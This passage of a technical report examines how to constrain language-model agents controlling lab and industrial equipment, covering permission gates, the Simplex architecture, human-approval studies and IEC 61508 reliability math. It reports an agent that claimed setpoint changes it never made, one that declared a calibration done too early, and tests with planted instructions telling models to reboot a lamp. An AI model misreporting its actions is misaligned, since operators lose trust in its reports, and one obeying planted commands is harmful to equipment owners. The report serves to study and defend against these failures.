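OPC UA offers better protection than Modbus. Each value has a data type, and the equipment can require users to log in and make some values read-only for them. But if the MCP server logs in with an engineer's account, the agent gets all the engineer's rights. Laboratory protocols have gaps too. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* cites a complaint that SiLA 2 cannot reserve an instrument for one user, but cautions that the complaint comes from the developers of a rival protocol. Without reservations, an agent and a scientist could send commands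 to the same arm in turn, and these could conflict even if each command was correct on its own.

### Agents in charge of a plant

In 2023, Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4 as a controller for heating and cooling in simulated buildings. At each step, they gave the model a short task description, example decisions and the current readings, then carried out its answer. GPT-4 performed about as well as controllers that had learned by extensive trial and error, and needed far fewer examples.

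This was a good result for a model that nobody had trained for the job. But the buildings were simulated, so every command took effect and every reading was available. At the live air-conditioning plant described earlier, the agent reported changes it had never made, a failure that such a test would miss.

Other kinds of AI have controlled real plants for longer. In 2018, Google let a learning system choose the cooling settings at several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and selected new settings. Each data centre's control system checked these against the operators' limits before applying them, and operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. In early 2022, a system from the automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation process at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting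 the valves itself.

Neither system was a language model. Each had one job and a short, fixed list of things it could adjust, so engineers could examine the whole list before giving the system control. They could not do this for a language model agent that has a `write_register` tool and a manual.

| What the agent does | Example | What happens before equipment moves |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Tecan's Introspect AI | A scientist decides whether to act |
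| Writes a program | Siemens's coding assistant | Engineers test the program and load it |
| Sets targets | The agent at the air-conditioning plant | A conventional controller follows the target |
| Commands equipment | Carnegie Mellon's laboratory agent | Drivers check the command |

### What a plant has that a workbench lacks

A plant with a dangerous process usually has several layers of protection. A controller holds the temperature at its target. If the temperature rises anyway, an alarm alerts a trained operator. If the operator does not respond in time, a safety system with its own sensor and valve shuts the process down.

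Take some round numbers. The controller loses control once in ten years, operators miss one alarm in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the accident rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year},$$

or one accident in 10,000 years. An agent with general write access can remove several layers without touching the temperature. If it raises the alarm limit to silence what looks like a nuisance alarm, the rate becomes one accident in 1,000 years. If it can also disable the safety system, every loss of control leads to an accident, once in ten years. The plant would run normally in the meantime, so nobody might notice that the protection had gone.

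Many safety controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program. This is a strong defence against an agent if people use it. In 2017, attackers reprogrammed safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where somebody had left the key in the program position.

Plants also usually require a written request, a review and a test before engineers alter a limit or a program, and the engineers have to update the operators' instructions. An agent that retunes a controller every night would make 365 changes a year, far too many for this process. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* proposes that laboratories approve a procedure and a budget in advance and have the agent refer significant departures to a person. A plant could do the same by approving a range for each setting, but testing those ranges takes work, because a controller with twelve settings,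 like the one for QuEra's laser, has 4,096 combinations of highest and lowest values alone.

Operators must be able to take over from an agent, and the right way to stop a machine depends on what it is doing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's authorisation triggers the correct response. An arm close to a person should stop immediately, but one holding a tray of hot parts above a conveyor may need to put the tray down first. Packaging machines often follow the PackML standard, which has separate states for holding, stopping and aborting. `write_coil` has no equivalent states, so cutting off the agent may leave the equipment on its last command, as with `set_pin`.

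### The case for deployment

Existing ways of working also have faults and dangers. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that AI control should be compared with a laboratory's current workflow, including its errors, delays, staffing costs and the plate changes at four in the morning that Song described. Song estimates that designing a protein on a computer costs about one cent, while testing it costs around $100. At those prices, a thousand candidates cost $10 to design and $100,000 to test, so most are never tested.

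Faster integration is the best-supported benefit. Besides Carnegie Mellon's eight hours and Song's six instruments, Virginie Ruetten at the Janelia Research Campus used MHS to unify a microscope rig that had needed seven programs from different vendors, started in a fixed order. Adding a camera used to take several days and now takes minutes. Ruetten also reports that the driver caps the laser's power, so an agent can't bleach a sample by accident. An agent using such a driver may be safer than a tired person starting seven programs by hand.

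Whether a laboratory should let an agent recover stopped equipment at night depends on how much harm a wrong recovery could do. Suppose a robotic workcell stops on one night in five, or 73 times a year. An agent that correctly fixes 90% of these stops would save about 66 runs a year from waiting until morning. If it makes 1% of the stops worse, it would do so less than once a year. Most laboratories would accept that risk if the worst outcome were a wasted plate, but they should not accept it if the worst outcome were a fire or a spilled culture of a dangerous pathogen, unless an interlock prevents it.

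Automation can keep people away from moving robot arms, toxic solvents and infectious material, but only if the agent finishes the job or leaves the machine in a safe condition. If it stops halfway and calls someone in at night to free a jammed arm, that person may face more danger than during a normal shift, with fewer colleagues nearby to help.

Fault detection requires the least trust, because an agent needs only read access to warn that a pump is running hotter each week. A plant can start there and compare the agent's warnings with what its engineers find. Giving the agent write access requires different evidence, little of which the MHS partners have published so far. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* calls for results from every trial, including excluded ones, and the amount of human help each needed. It also calls for tests with outdated readings, conflicting commands and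 revoked access.

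## Software checks between the agent and the device

A software gate checks each of an agent's commands before it reaches a device and blocks those that break its rules. The air-conditioning plant where an agent reported changes it had never made had such a gate. *Narrow and Deep* reports that the gate received 61 commands in the 14 live runs and refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setting that the agent was not allowed to change in that run. In 11 of these, the setting was the chilled-water temperature. The agent had a sensible reason to try, because the plant knowledge given to it recommends adjusting that temperature together with the air temperature. One run ended early, after five refusals in a row, because the agent kept requesting changes after reaching a cumulative limit.

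### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers dealt with untrusted controllers long before language models existed. One solution is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine and a simple, trusted controller serves as a backup. A monitor switches control to the backup before the machine can reach a state from which the backup could not recover.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with sorting. Suppose one sorting program is fast but nobody has been able to verify it, and another is slow but proven correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not to add, change or delete any. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list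 instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

Physical commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a single command is right. The monitor therefore allows a command only if it would leave the machine in a recoverable state. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller for normal use and a second one based on the much older control laws of the 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second one can handle.

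For the drying box, the agent is the complex controller, and the simple one only has to open the relay. Suppose the heating element stores enough heat to warm the box by another 2 degrees after the relay opens, and the monitor reads the temperature every ten seconds. The box can gain almost 0.2 degrees between readings, so the monitor has to take over at about 57.8 °C to keep the box below 60 °C. In an incubator of living cells, an open relay isn't safe for long, so the simple controller would have to be a thermostat.

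Many gates for agents have no such fallback. Suppose the agent turns the heater on by closing the relay with a valid command, then makes a formatting mistake in every later command. A gate that only blocks commands will reject them all, including the one to switch off, so the heater will stay on, whereas a Simplex monitor would open the relay.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part runs on time and works correctly despite every fault it is meant to handle. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, met the first condition by running a neural network and its safety monitor in two isolated virtual machines on the same chip. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate the region from which the safe controller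 recovers. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so they used simpler limits, of the kind that restrict speed or distance from obstacles. They warn that designers need to work out a new switching rule for each system, and that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable.

This makes it hard to extend Simplex's guarantees to a general-purpose agent, which may run a microscope one day and a drying box the next. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that language models give industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted proposer and an independent check, but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system.

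### The Device Context Protocol

The Device Context Protocol, which appeared earlier for its speed and its dry runs, is a gate for small devices. Each device has a manifest, a file that lists every command with its units, its permitted range and the permission it requires. An entry for the drying box might look like this:

```yaml
- name: set_temperature
  params:
    target: { type: float, unit: celsius, range: [20, 45] }
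  capability: box.heat
  idempotent: true
  dry_run: true
```

A program called the bridge, which runs on a computer between the agent and the device, reads the manifest. It gives the agent's session a signed token that lists the session's permissions and expires after a set time. When a command arrives, the bridge checks that the token is valid and covers the required permission. It also rejects unknown commands, unknown parameters, and parameter values that have the wrong type or fall outside the allowed range. If the command passes these checks, the bridge sends it to the device as a short binary message.

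The tool description that the model reads includes the unit, which should make the model less likely to send 72 in Fahrenheit to a device that uses a different unit. The device can stay simple. On an ESP32, the protocol adds only 27.6 KB of program code and 0.6 KB of working memory. However, the device normally accepts any message it receives, so the protection depends on the bridge being the only way to reach it. An optional signature on each message helps when several machines share a connection.

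Yang tested the protocol on a smart lamp with commands to set the brightness, change a text label and reboot the lamp. Five models received 60 prompts designed to cause errors, three times each, and produced 675 tool calls. Yang then ran every call through the bridge and through the checks of three alternatives: plain MCP, IoT-MCP, and a well-written OpenAPI specification, which is a common way to describe web services.

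The clearest result is that the bridge blocked all 138 of the models' attempts to reboot the lamp without permission. Plain MCP and IoT-MCP blocked none, since their tool schemas have no field for what a caller may do. In the tests with planted instructions, the bridge blocked 125 of 160 calls (78%), compared with 1% for the two MCP versions. OpenAPI matched the bridge on both tests, so the benefit comes from declaring limits and permissions rather than from this particular protocol. Part of the gap also comes from how the tools were written, because an MCP schema can contain ranges and text limits too.

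The 78% is weak evidence of how often the protocol would stop a planted command to a heater. In 153 of the 160 calls, the model had only copied the planted text into the lamp's label. The other seven followed the instruction to reboot, and the bridge blocked all of them. The rest of the score comes from limits on the label's length and characters, which Yang added after a first run in which the bridge caught only 30% of such calls.

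The bridge's range checks blocked only 11% of the calls in the out-of-range tests and 6% in the unit tests, mostly because the models had already corrected the number. For example, when a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, the models usually sent 100.

The test covers one harmless device and older models, none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The protocol's tokens can't limit how often a command runs, so they can't stop an agent from wearing out a relay.

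### One authorisation for one call

Checking the agent's output is harder for the gate at Duke University and the University of Maryland, because there the agent writes whole programs. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers let Claude Opus 4.8 run a trapped-ion experiment, which holds charged atoms in an electric field and controls them with lasers. The researchers designed the gate for an agent that means no harm but may make mistakes or read misleading text.

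A script passes through several steps before it can run:

1. The agent submits the script as a tool call, which goes to the gate first.
2. The gate scans the code for forbidden operations, such as commands to the host computer.
3. A simulator on a separate machine runs the script and records every operation it would perform, including each laser frequency, voltage and pulse.
4. The gate compares each operation with limits that a person has set for that device. It blocks the script if a value is too high or too low, and refers it to a person if the device has no entry.
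5. If everything passes, the gate issues an authorisation for that exact call, which works once.

The agent therefore can't get approval for one script and run another. If the drying box had this gate, an authorisation to heat for 300 seconds would not cover 3,000 seconds or a second 300-second run. For sensitive operations, a person issues the authorisation instead and may allow a fixed number of repeats. No language model takes part in any of these decisions, so planted text can't manipulate one into approving an action.

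The researchers kept the most hazardous equipment away from the agent. The gate rejects any script that uses the vacuum chamber's oxygen inlet valve. The oven that supplies atoms runs from a separate power supply, and the agent has no connection to it.

Within these limits, the agent built a complete calibration in five stages, each from a short request and data about the hardware. It cooled the ions with lasers, found the right laser frequency, cooled the ions further, and measured how well the laser controlled them. Only the further cooling needed advice from the operator, who asked for better measurements and a faster sequence. The agent then cut the cooling sequence from 80 to 19 milliseconds.

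The agent also learned to cancel magnetic noise from the power lines by controlling a separate waveform generator. This correction made the signal last about 1.5 milliseconds instead of about 180 microseconds. This time the operator had to step in repeatedly, because the agent kept adjusting the same two settings after they had stopped helping and declared the job finished too early. When the researchers asked the model the same questions in a new session, it answered them correctly. The gate could not have helped here, because a script can stay within every limit without being useful.

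The gate approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in a test for false alarms. In adversarial tests, it blocked every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, but it let through some scripts outside its intended scope.

The simulator only partly checks programs that react to measurements. It always returns the same reading, zero detected photons, so it follows just one path through the program. This limitation matters a great deal for other hardware. Suppose a script for the drying box heats for a minute if the temperature is below 30 °C and for an hour otherwise. A simulator that always reports 20 °C would test only the one-minute heating. Testing every path quickly becomes impractical, since 20 measurements with two outcomes each give more than a million paths.

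The gate rejects scripts when it detects that they depend on a measurement, but it can miss some. These limits had little effect on the researchers because their calibration scripts fix every operation in advance. The most useful script an agent could write for the drying box, however, would be a thermostat, which reacts to measurements, so the gate would reject it or check only part of it.

### Tracking what has actually happened

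Neither of these gates checks whether a command worked. ADF-EA, the layer that Li and colleagues built at Huawei, keeps a record of effects and uses it to decide which command may come next. Each command has a contract that specifies the conditions for using it, its intended effect, the evidence that would confirm the effect, and the rules for recovery.

In one simulated example, an agent is allowed to request a temperature from 20 to 100 °C. The step that aims for 80 °C counts as complete only after three consecutive readings between 79 and 81 °C. The readings must come from a sensor separate from the heater and be no more than 20 seconds old. Until then, ADF-EA treats the outcome as unresolved, even if the heater has returned OK.

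ADF-EA then enforces the distinctions described earlier for the cabinet. The agent may retry after a confirmed failure and may restore an effect that has been lost, but when evidence is missing it may only take another reading or stop. A retry also requires the contract's permission and remaining retry budget. The agent cannot clear an unresolved outcome or reset the budget by rewriting the plan.

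Li and colleagues also prove that if an agent gets the same information whether or not a command worked, and the command must not take effect twice, no controller can guarantee that it finishes, never repeats the action and never reports a false success. Suppose the command adds a reagent. To be sure of finishing, the agent has to try again if the first attempt failed. But it can't tell failure from success, so it will also try again after a success and add the reagent twice. Only another source of information, such as a scale under the vessel, can remove the problem.

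The main comparison used 17 simulated situations, with faults such as old readings, evidence about the wrong object and lost replies. In 14 of them the task could be completed properly, and in the other three the right response was to stop. The researchers compared ADF-EA with sending commands directly and with their own versions of two published methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls.

| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | Direct |
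|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with adequate evidence (of 14) | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Commands sent that broke a rule | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Improper repeats | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Stopped safely (of 3) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped unnecessarily (of 14) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

ADF-EA avoided improper commands without abandoning tasks it could finish. But the researchers chose the situations and wrote the rules, the devices were simple on/off simulations, and the tests did not involve a language model. The 17 situations were variations on three tasks, and each situation was run once per method.

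Smaller tests with a language model in simulated homes gave similar results. When somebody closed a container that the agent had opened, the agent reopened it and finished the task in all three runs. When the simulator hid the evidence that an object was in place, ADF-EA blocked four attempts to place it again, and the agent eventually stopped in all three runs. The agent failed the task because of this caution, even though the object had been in place the whole time.

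A gate can also fail because of errors in its own checks. In a separate test of six new combinations of known commands, ADF-EA could not start one of the six because it required some command to bring about a condition that was already true. The other three methods completed all six. The checks can also take extra time. In one set of tests, agents needed 118 model calls with ADF-EA and 89 without it, partly because they kept proposing commands it had blocked.

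### Which errors each design catches

| Error | Example with the drying box | Device Context Protocol | Trapped-ion gate | ADF-EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | Target of 300 °C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not permitted | Unlocking the front door | Yes | Yes, or refers it to a person | Yes |
| Wrong state | Heating with the door open | No | No | If the contract includes the door and a sensor reports it |
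| Unverified effect | The heater is dead but the device returns OK | No | No | If the contract requires a temperature reading |
| Valid but unwise | 45 °C with wax parts inside | No | Only if a person reviews the call | No |

Every "yes" in the table holds only if someone has entered the right limit or permission. The problem in the last row is the hardest to prevent with fixed rules. *OperAItor* (2026), which studies agents that operate simulated chemical processes, observes that a command can name a real controller, stay within its range, and still make the process worse or bring an emergency shutdown closer. Blocking every command would prevent this but would also stop the agent from helping the plant recover.

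*OperAItor* compares five kinds of check. The simplest tests only whether the equipment can carry out the command. The others are a review by a second language model, a prediction from a simulated copy of the plant, a set of fixed rules, and fixed rules combined with a prediction. The plant's interlocks stay active under all five. A second model could flag a command to heat a box containing wax parts to 45 °C, but only if someone had included the box's contents in its input.

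### Asking a person

Evidence, mostly from coding and office software, suggests that having the owner approve each command does not work well, even though the owner knows what is in the box.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

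An automated classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised the total to 89.6%, because they refused only six commands that the classifier had let through. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with a heater in their own home. However, the commands in the test were more clearly dangerous than one like "set pin 5 high".

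The content of an approval request makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or reject an office agent's actions. Some actions broke a restriction the user had set at the start, often in a way that only the earlier steps revealed.

| What the request contained | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time to decide |
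|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Original restriction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

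For the drying box, a useful request might read: "Heat for five minutes. The box is at 30 °C and should reach 36.5 °C. You said it contains wax parts, which soften at 40 °C." The owner can judge this request without knowing what pin 5 does. As with any confirmation, the software, not the agent, should supply these facts. It can take them from the sensor and the owner's notes.

Developers often get user review wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the approval request showed the command but not what it would do.

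People hesitate to commit to rules set in advance, even though such rules should reduce the number of approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted seven actions that nobody had asked for, such as buying a pass to an airport lounge. People who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these. Those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions.

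*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A gate that learns from past approvals could therefore permanently allow an action that the owner approved only because they were tired.

Approving requests also takes the owner's time. Holding the drying box at 30 °C means closing the relay about 195 times a day. If the owner took 33 seconds over each request, approvals would take 1.8 hours a day, spread over day and night. Few owners would keep this up, and approving every request without reading it would be no safer than having no approval step.

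It makes more sense to approve a whole job once than to approve each request. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an automated laboratory where a person approves the aim of a series of experiments, the method, the sample wells, the volume of each injection and the total budget. The agent then works within those limits and cannot approve a new series itself. The Stop button cancels what the agent is doing, but the instrument finishes any injection it has already started. Anthropic's data offer some support for approving plans, since its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents and only 3% of individual requests. Users may have rejected many of those plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

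Somebody still needs to watch the first runs. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), an agent learned to operate a microscope as an operator's apprentice, needing permission for every action at first and working more freely later. During one of the later runs, the operator noticed that the agent's way of shaking part of the instrument made each shake far longer than planned, and corrected it. A request to approve the shake would probably have shown the planned length and so would not have revealed the error.

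### Limits and readings

A gate can enforce only the limits that somebody wrote. Wang, Qi and colleagues make the operator responsible for these limits, including limits on combinations, such as the total power of several channels that feed one laser beam. Limits on combinations are easy to overlook. If the owner of the drying box adds a second 500 W heater and allows each heater six minutes in any twenty, the two together can heat the box to 86 °C even though each stays within its own limit.

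Limits also go out of date. To save time, the trapped-ion gate stores its approval of each script that passes and does not simulate that script again. If the operator tightens a limit, a script approved under the old limit can still run until the operator deletes the stored approval. The owner who replaces filament with wax parts would have to lower the maximum from 45 °C and also delete the approval of every script that had passed at 45 °C.

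Even correct limits don't help if the readings are wrong. If the temperature sensor hangs outside the box and reports 20 °C, a gate that forbids heating above 45 °C will allow heating indefinitely. ADF-EA could increase the risk, because it would treat the reading as evidence that the heater had failed, and the contract might then permit a retry. Its guarantees depend on sound evidence and on every command passing through ADF-EA.

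A second sensor that only the gate reads would reveal the fault. A gate set to open the relay whenever the two sensors differ by more than 5 degrees would do so about three and a half minutes after heating begins, when the box reaches 25 °C. The box still needs a wired cut-off that uses neither the readings nor the gate's list of limits, in case both sensors come loose or the relay welds shut.

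## What functional safety standards would require

A wired cut-off on the drying box has to work when the agent, the gate and the firmware have all failed. The more often they fail, the more reliable it has to be. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that sets such requirements and checks whether equipment meets them. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and several industries have their own standards that follow the same approach.

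### Setting a target for the cut-off

Under IEC 61508, engineers identify the hazards, assign a safety function to each, decide how reliable that function has to be, and show that the design achieves that reliability. A safety function brings the system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For the drying box, the hazard is a fire if the relay stays closed, and the safety function is to cut the heater's power when the box gets too hot.

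Engineers should try to remove a hazard before they add protection. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the order of preference in IEC 61508: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. Fitting a 150 W heater instead of a 500 W one changes the design, and a thermal cut-off is a protective device. An instruction telling the agent not to overheat the box is closest to information for users.

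Suppose the owner keeps the 500 W heater, the agent leaves the relay closed about once a year, and one in twenty of these incidents would start a fire if nothing intervened. That would mean one fire every 20 years. If the owner will accept one every 10,000 years, the cut-off has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500. It may therefore fail on at most one in 500 demands (occasions when a safety function has to act).

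IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. It uses two scales, one for functions that rarely have to act and one for those that act often or all the time. The figures below are from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) and, for failures per hour, from IEC (2003), the first edition of a related standard for process plants.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
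|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A risk reduction of 500 puts the cut-off in SIL 2. Whether it gets there depends partly on how often the owner tests it, because a broken cut-off gives no sign until somebody needs it. If it fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda$ and the owner tests it at intervals of $T$, a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, and the probability of failure on demand is about

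$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

If a cut-off fails dangerously once in 25 years on average and is tested every five weeks, the average probability that it fails when needed is 0.04 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.002, or one in 500. With one test a year, the probability rises to one in 50, which is only SIL 1.

Such a figure can depend heavily on the assumptions behind it. The 61508 Association gives the example of a system that protects a process from high pressure, with three sensors, duplicated logic and two valve assemblies. The first calculation gives a risk reduction of 777. More realistic allowances for failures that affect several parts at once lower it to 717, and allowing for tests that miss some faults lowers it to 295. The valves account for about 80% of the remaining failure probability and the logic for less than 0.1%.

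Shared causes of failure also limit how much safety a second cut-off adds. If two of the cut-offs above failed independently, both would fail on about one demand in 190,000. If a tenth of their failures have a common cause, such as both being mounted too far from the heat, both would fail on about one in 4,900. The same limit applies when one language model checks another, and two models trained on much the same text may share far more than a tenth of their mistakes.

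### Random and systematic failures

These calculations concern random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular relay contact will wear out or a wire will break, but the average failure rate across many such parts is fairly steady. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the software or the instructions, and only a change to one of these can eliminate it. According to the IEC, nobody can quantify systematic failures statistically, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

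A language model's errors are systematic in this sense. New instructions stopped Claude from retrying in Genentech's foaming well, which a new server would not have done. The tendency to err comes from the model's training, its prompt and the tool descriptions, and every copy of the agent has it. The errors can still look random because the same request may produce a good command once and a bad one the next time.

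IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures mainly by controlling how people develop and change a system. Developers write a specification, review the design against it, test each part and keep records, with stricter demands at higher safety integrity levels. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this process fits machine learning badly because the training data takes the place of a specification, leaving no separate requirements to trace and test. Training data added to reduce one risk can also weaken the model's handling of another.

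Test results alone, however good, would therefore not qualify an agent for a SIL. They can still show that an agent falls short of one, and TR 5469 accepts statistical confidence limits as part of a safety justification if the test data are similar enough to real use.

### How much testing an agent would need

Suppose an agent issues two commands an hour to equipment that has no other protection. To stay below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1, it must issue fewer than 5 dangerous commands in a million.

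If each command is dangerous with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ commands in a row without a dangerous one is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a given $p$ with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a limit of 5 dangerous commands in a million, the test has to run for about 600,000 commands without a dangerous one, or 34 years at two an hour. If one dangerous command occurs, the test has to run for about 950,000 commands in total, or 54 years.

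| Commands without a dangerous one | Time at two an hour | Highest dangerous share not ruled out | Dangerous commands a year at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 hours | 39% | 6,900 |
| 3,000 | 2 months | 0.1% | 17 |
| 52,500 | 3 years | 0.006% | 1 |
| 600,000 | 34 years | 0.0005% | 0.09 (one in 11 years) |

The first row covers flawless tests with only six trials, such as Carnegie Mellon's fault tests. Two months without an incident is consistent with an average of more than one dangerous command a month, though it would reassure most owners.

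The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Thousands of commands to a box whose sensor is properly attached don't test what the agent does when the sensor has come loose. Running a hundred boxes at once would cut 34 years to about four months, but if all of them contain filament, the trials don't test how the agent handles wax parts. The agent must also stay the same, because a new model, a rewritten prompt or a changed tool description can introduce new errors, and earlier results may no longer apply. No provider is likely to keep one model unchanged for 34 years.

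Testers can save time by concentrating on difficult situations. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events in the test data more often than they occur in practice. Suppose one command in a thousand comes at a moment when a mistake would be easy, for instance after a sensor fault. If the agent makes a dangerous choice at fewer than 0.5% of those moments, its overall rate can stay below 5 in a million, and 600 tests without a failure would be enough to show that. But the testers would have to know which situations are difficult and how often they arise, and the agent would have to make no dangerous mistakes the rest of the time, which is also hard to establish.

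Researchers are starting to define measurements for this purpose. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measures that cover an agent's whole sequence of actions, including the rate of unsafe actions, whether the agent waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. The framework is not a safety standard, but its results could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis.

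The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, also matters for an agent that has no safety function. HSE's *Control systems*, a guide from the British regulator, uses it as the lowest dangerous failure rate that a company may claim for an ordinary control system. A company that claims a lower rate is treating the controller as a safety system and has to design it as one. Even a claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour needs support from experience with similar systems, a reliability analysis or industry data. Two months of operation without a dangerous failure would only support a rate 200 times as high.

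### More commands, more demands

An agent can make a cut-off less protective without altering it, by causing it to act more often. If the agent leaves the relay closed once a month instead of once a year, the cut-off has to act twelve times as often. It also no longer counts as low-demand, because HSE limits that class to safety functions that have to act no more than once a year.

For a low-demand function, engineers multiply the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand. At higher rates this simple product gives too high a number, because several demands may follow a single failure of the cut-off. After the first of them the owner will presumably notice the overheated box and replace the part. If demands arrive at random at a rate $D$, the rate at which overheating first gets past a broken cut-off is about

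$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-DT}}{DT}\right).$$

The table applies both methods to the cut-off that fails once in 25 years and has a test every five weeks.

| Demands | Time between failures to stop the heater, by the simple product | By the fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 500 years | 517 years |
| One a month | 42 years | 60 years |
| One a day | 1.4 years | 26 years |

At one demand a year, the two methods nearly agree. At one demand a day, the product gives a failure to stop the heater every 17 months, even though the cut-off breaks only once in 25 years. The fuller calculation gives a figure close to 25 years, because at that rate a demand almost always comes between a breakdown and the next test.

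Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* equates the hazard rate of a high-demand safety function with the function's rate of dangerous failures per hour. The IEC also recommends using this hourly rate when demands on the function come more than once a year.

This makes the requirement on the cut-off much stricter. With one demand a month and a fire in one of twenty failures, the existing cut-off would allow a fire about once every 1,200 years, while the target is once every 10,000. To meet the target, the cut-off must fail dangerously no more than once in 500 years, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. That is still SIL 2 on the hourly scale, but the part has to be twenty times as reliable as before.

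More frequent tests would help only up to a point. As a rule of thumb, HSE recommends testing low-demand systems at intervals of about a tenth of the average time between demands and between failures. A system with one demand a year would need a test every five weeks, but one with a demand every month would need a test every three days, which few owners would keep up.

Preventing demands on the cut-off is easier. If the agent can only choose a target up to 45 °C and a thermostat in the firmware switches the relay, a bad command no longer triggers the cut-off. The owner should also count how often the cut-off opens. Three openings in a year would show that the original assumption of one was probably too low, even if nothing caught fire.

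If a company replaces an existing controller with an agent, its old safety calculation would no longer be valid. The safety system may have been adequate for a controller that failed once in eleven years, but HSE expects designers to take account of any ordinary control system whose failure can raise the demand rate.

### Household heaters

Two IEC standards would matter most for a heater sold to the public. IEC 60335-1 covers the safety of the whole appliance, and IEC 60730-1 covers the automatic controls inside it.

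IEC 60730-1 divides control functions into three classes. Class A functions, such as a display or an ordinary timer, are not relied on for safety. Class B functions prevent unsafe operation and would normally include a software cut-off. Class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions, for example in a gas burner control.

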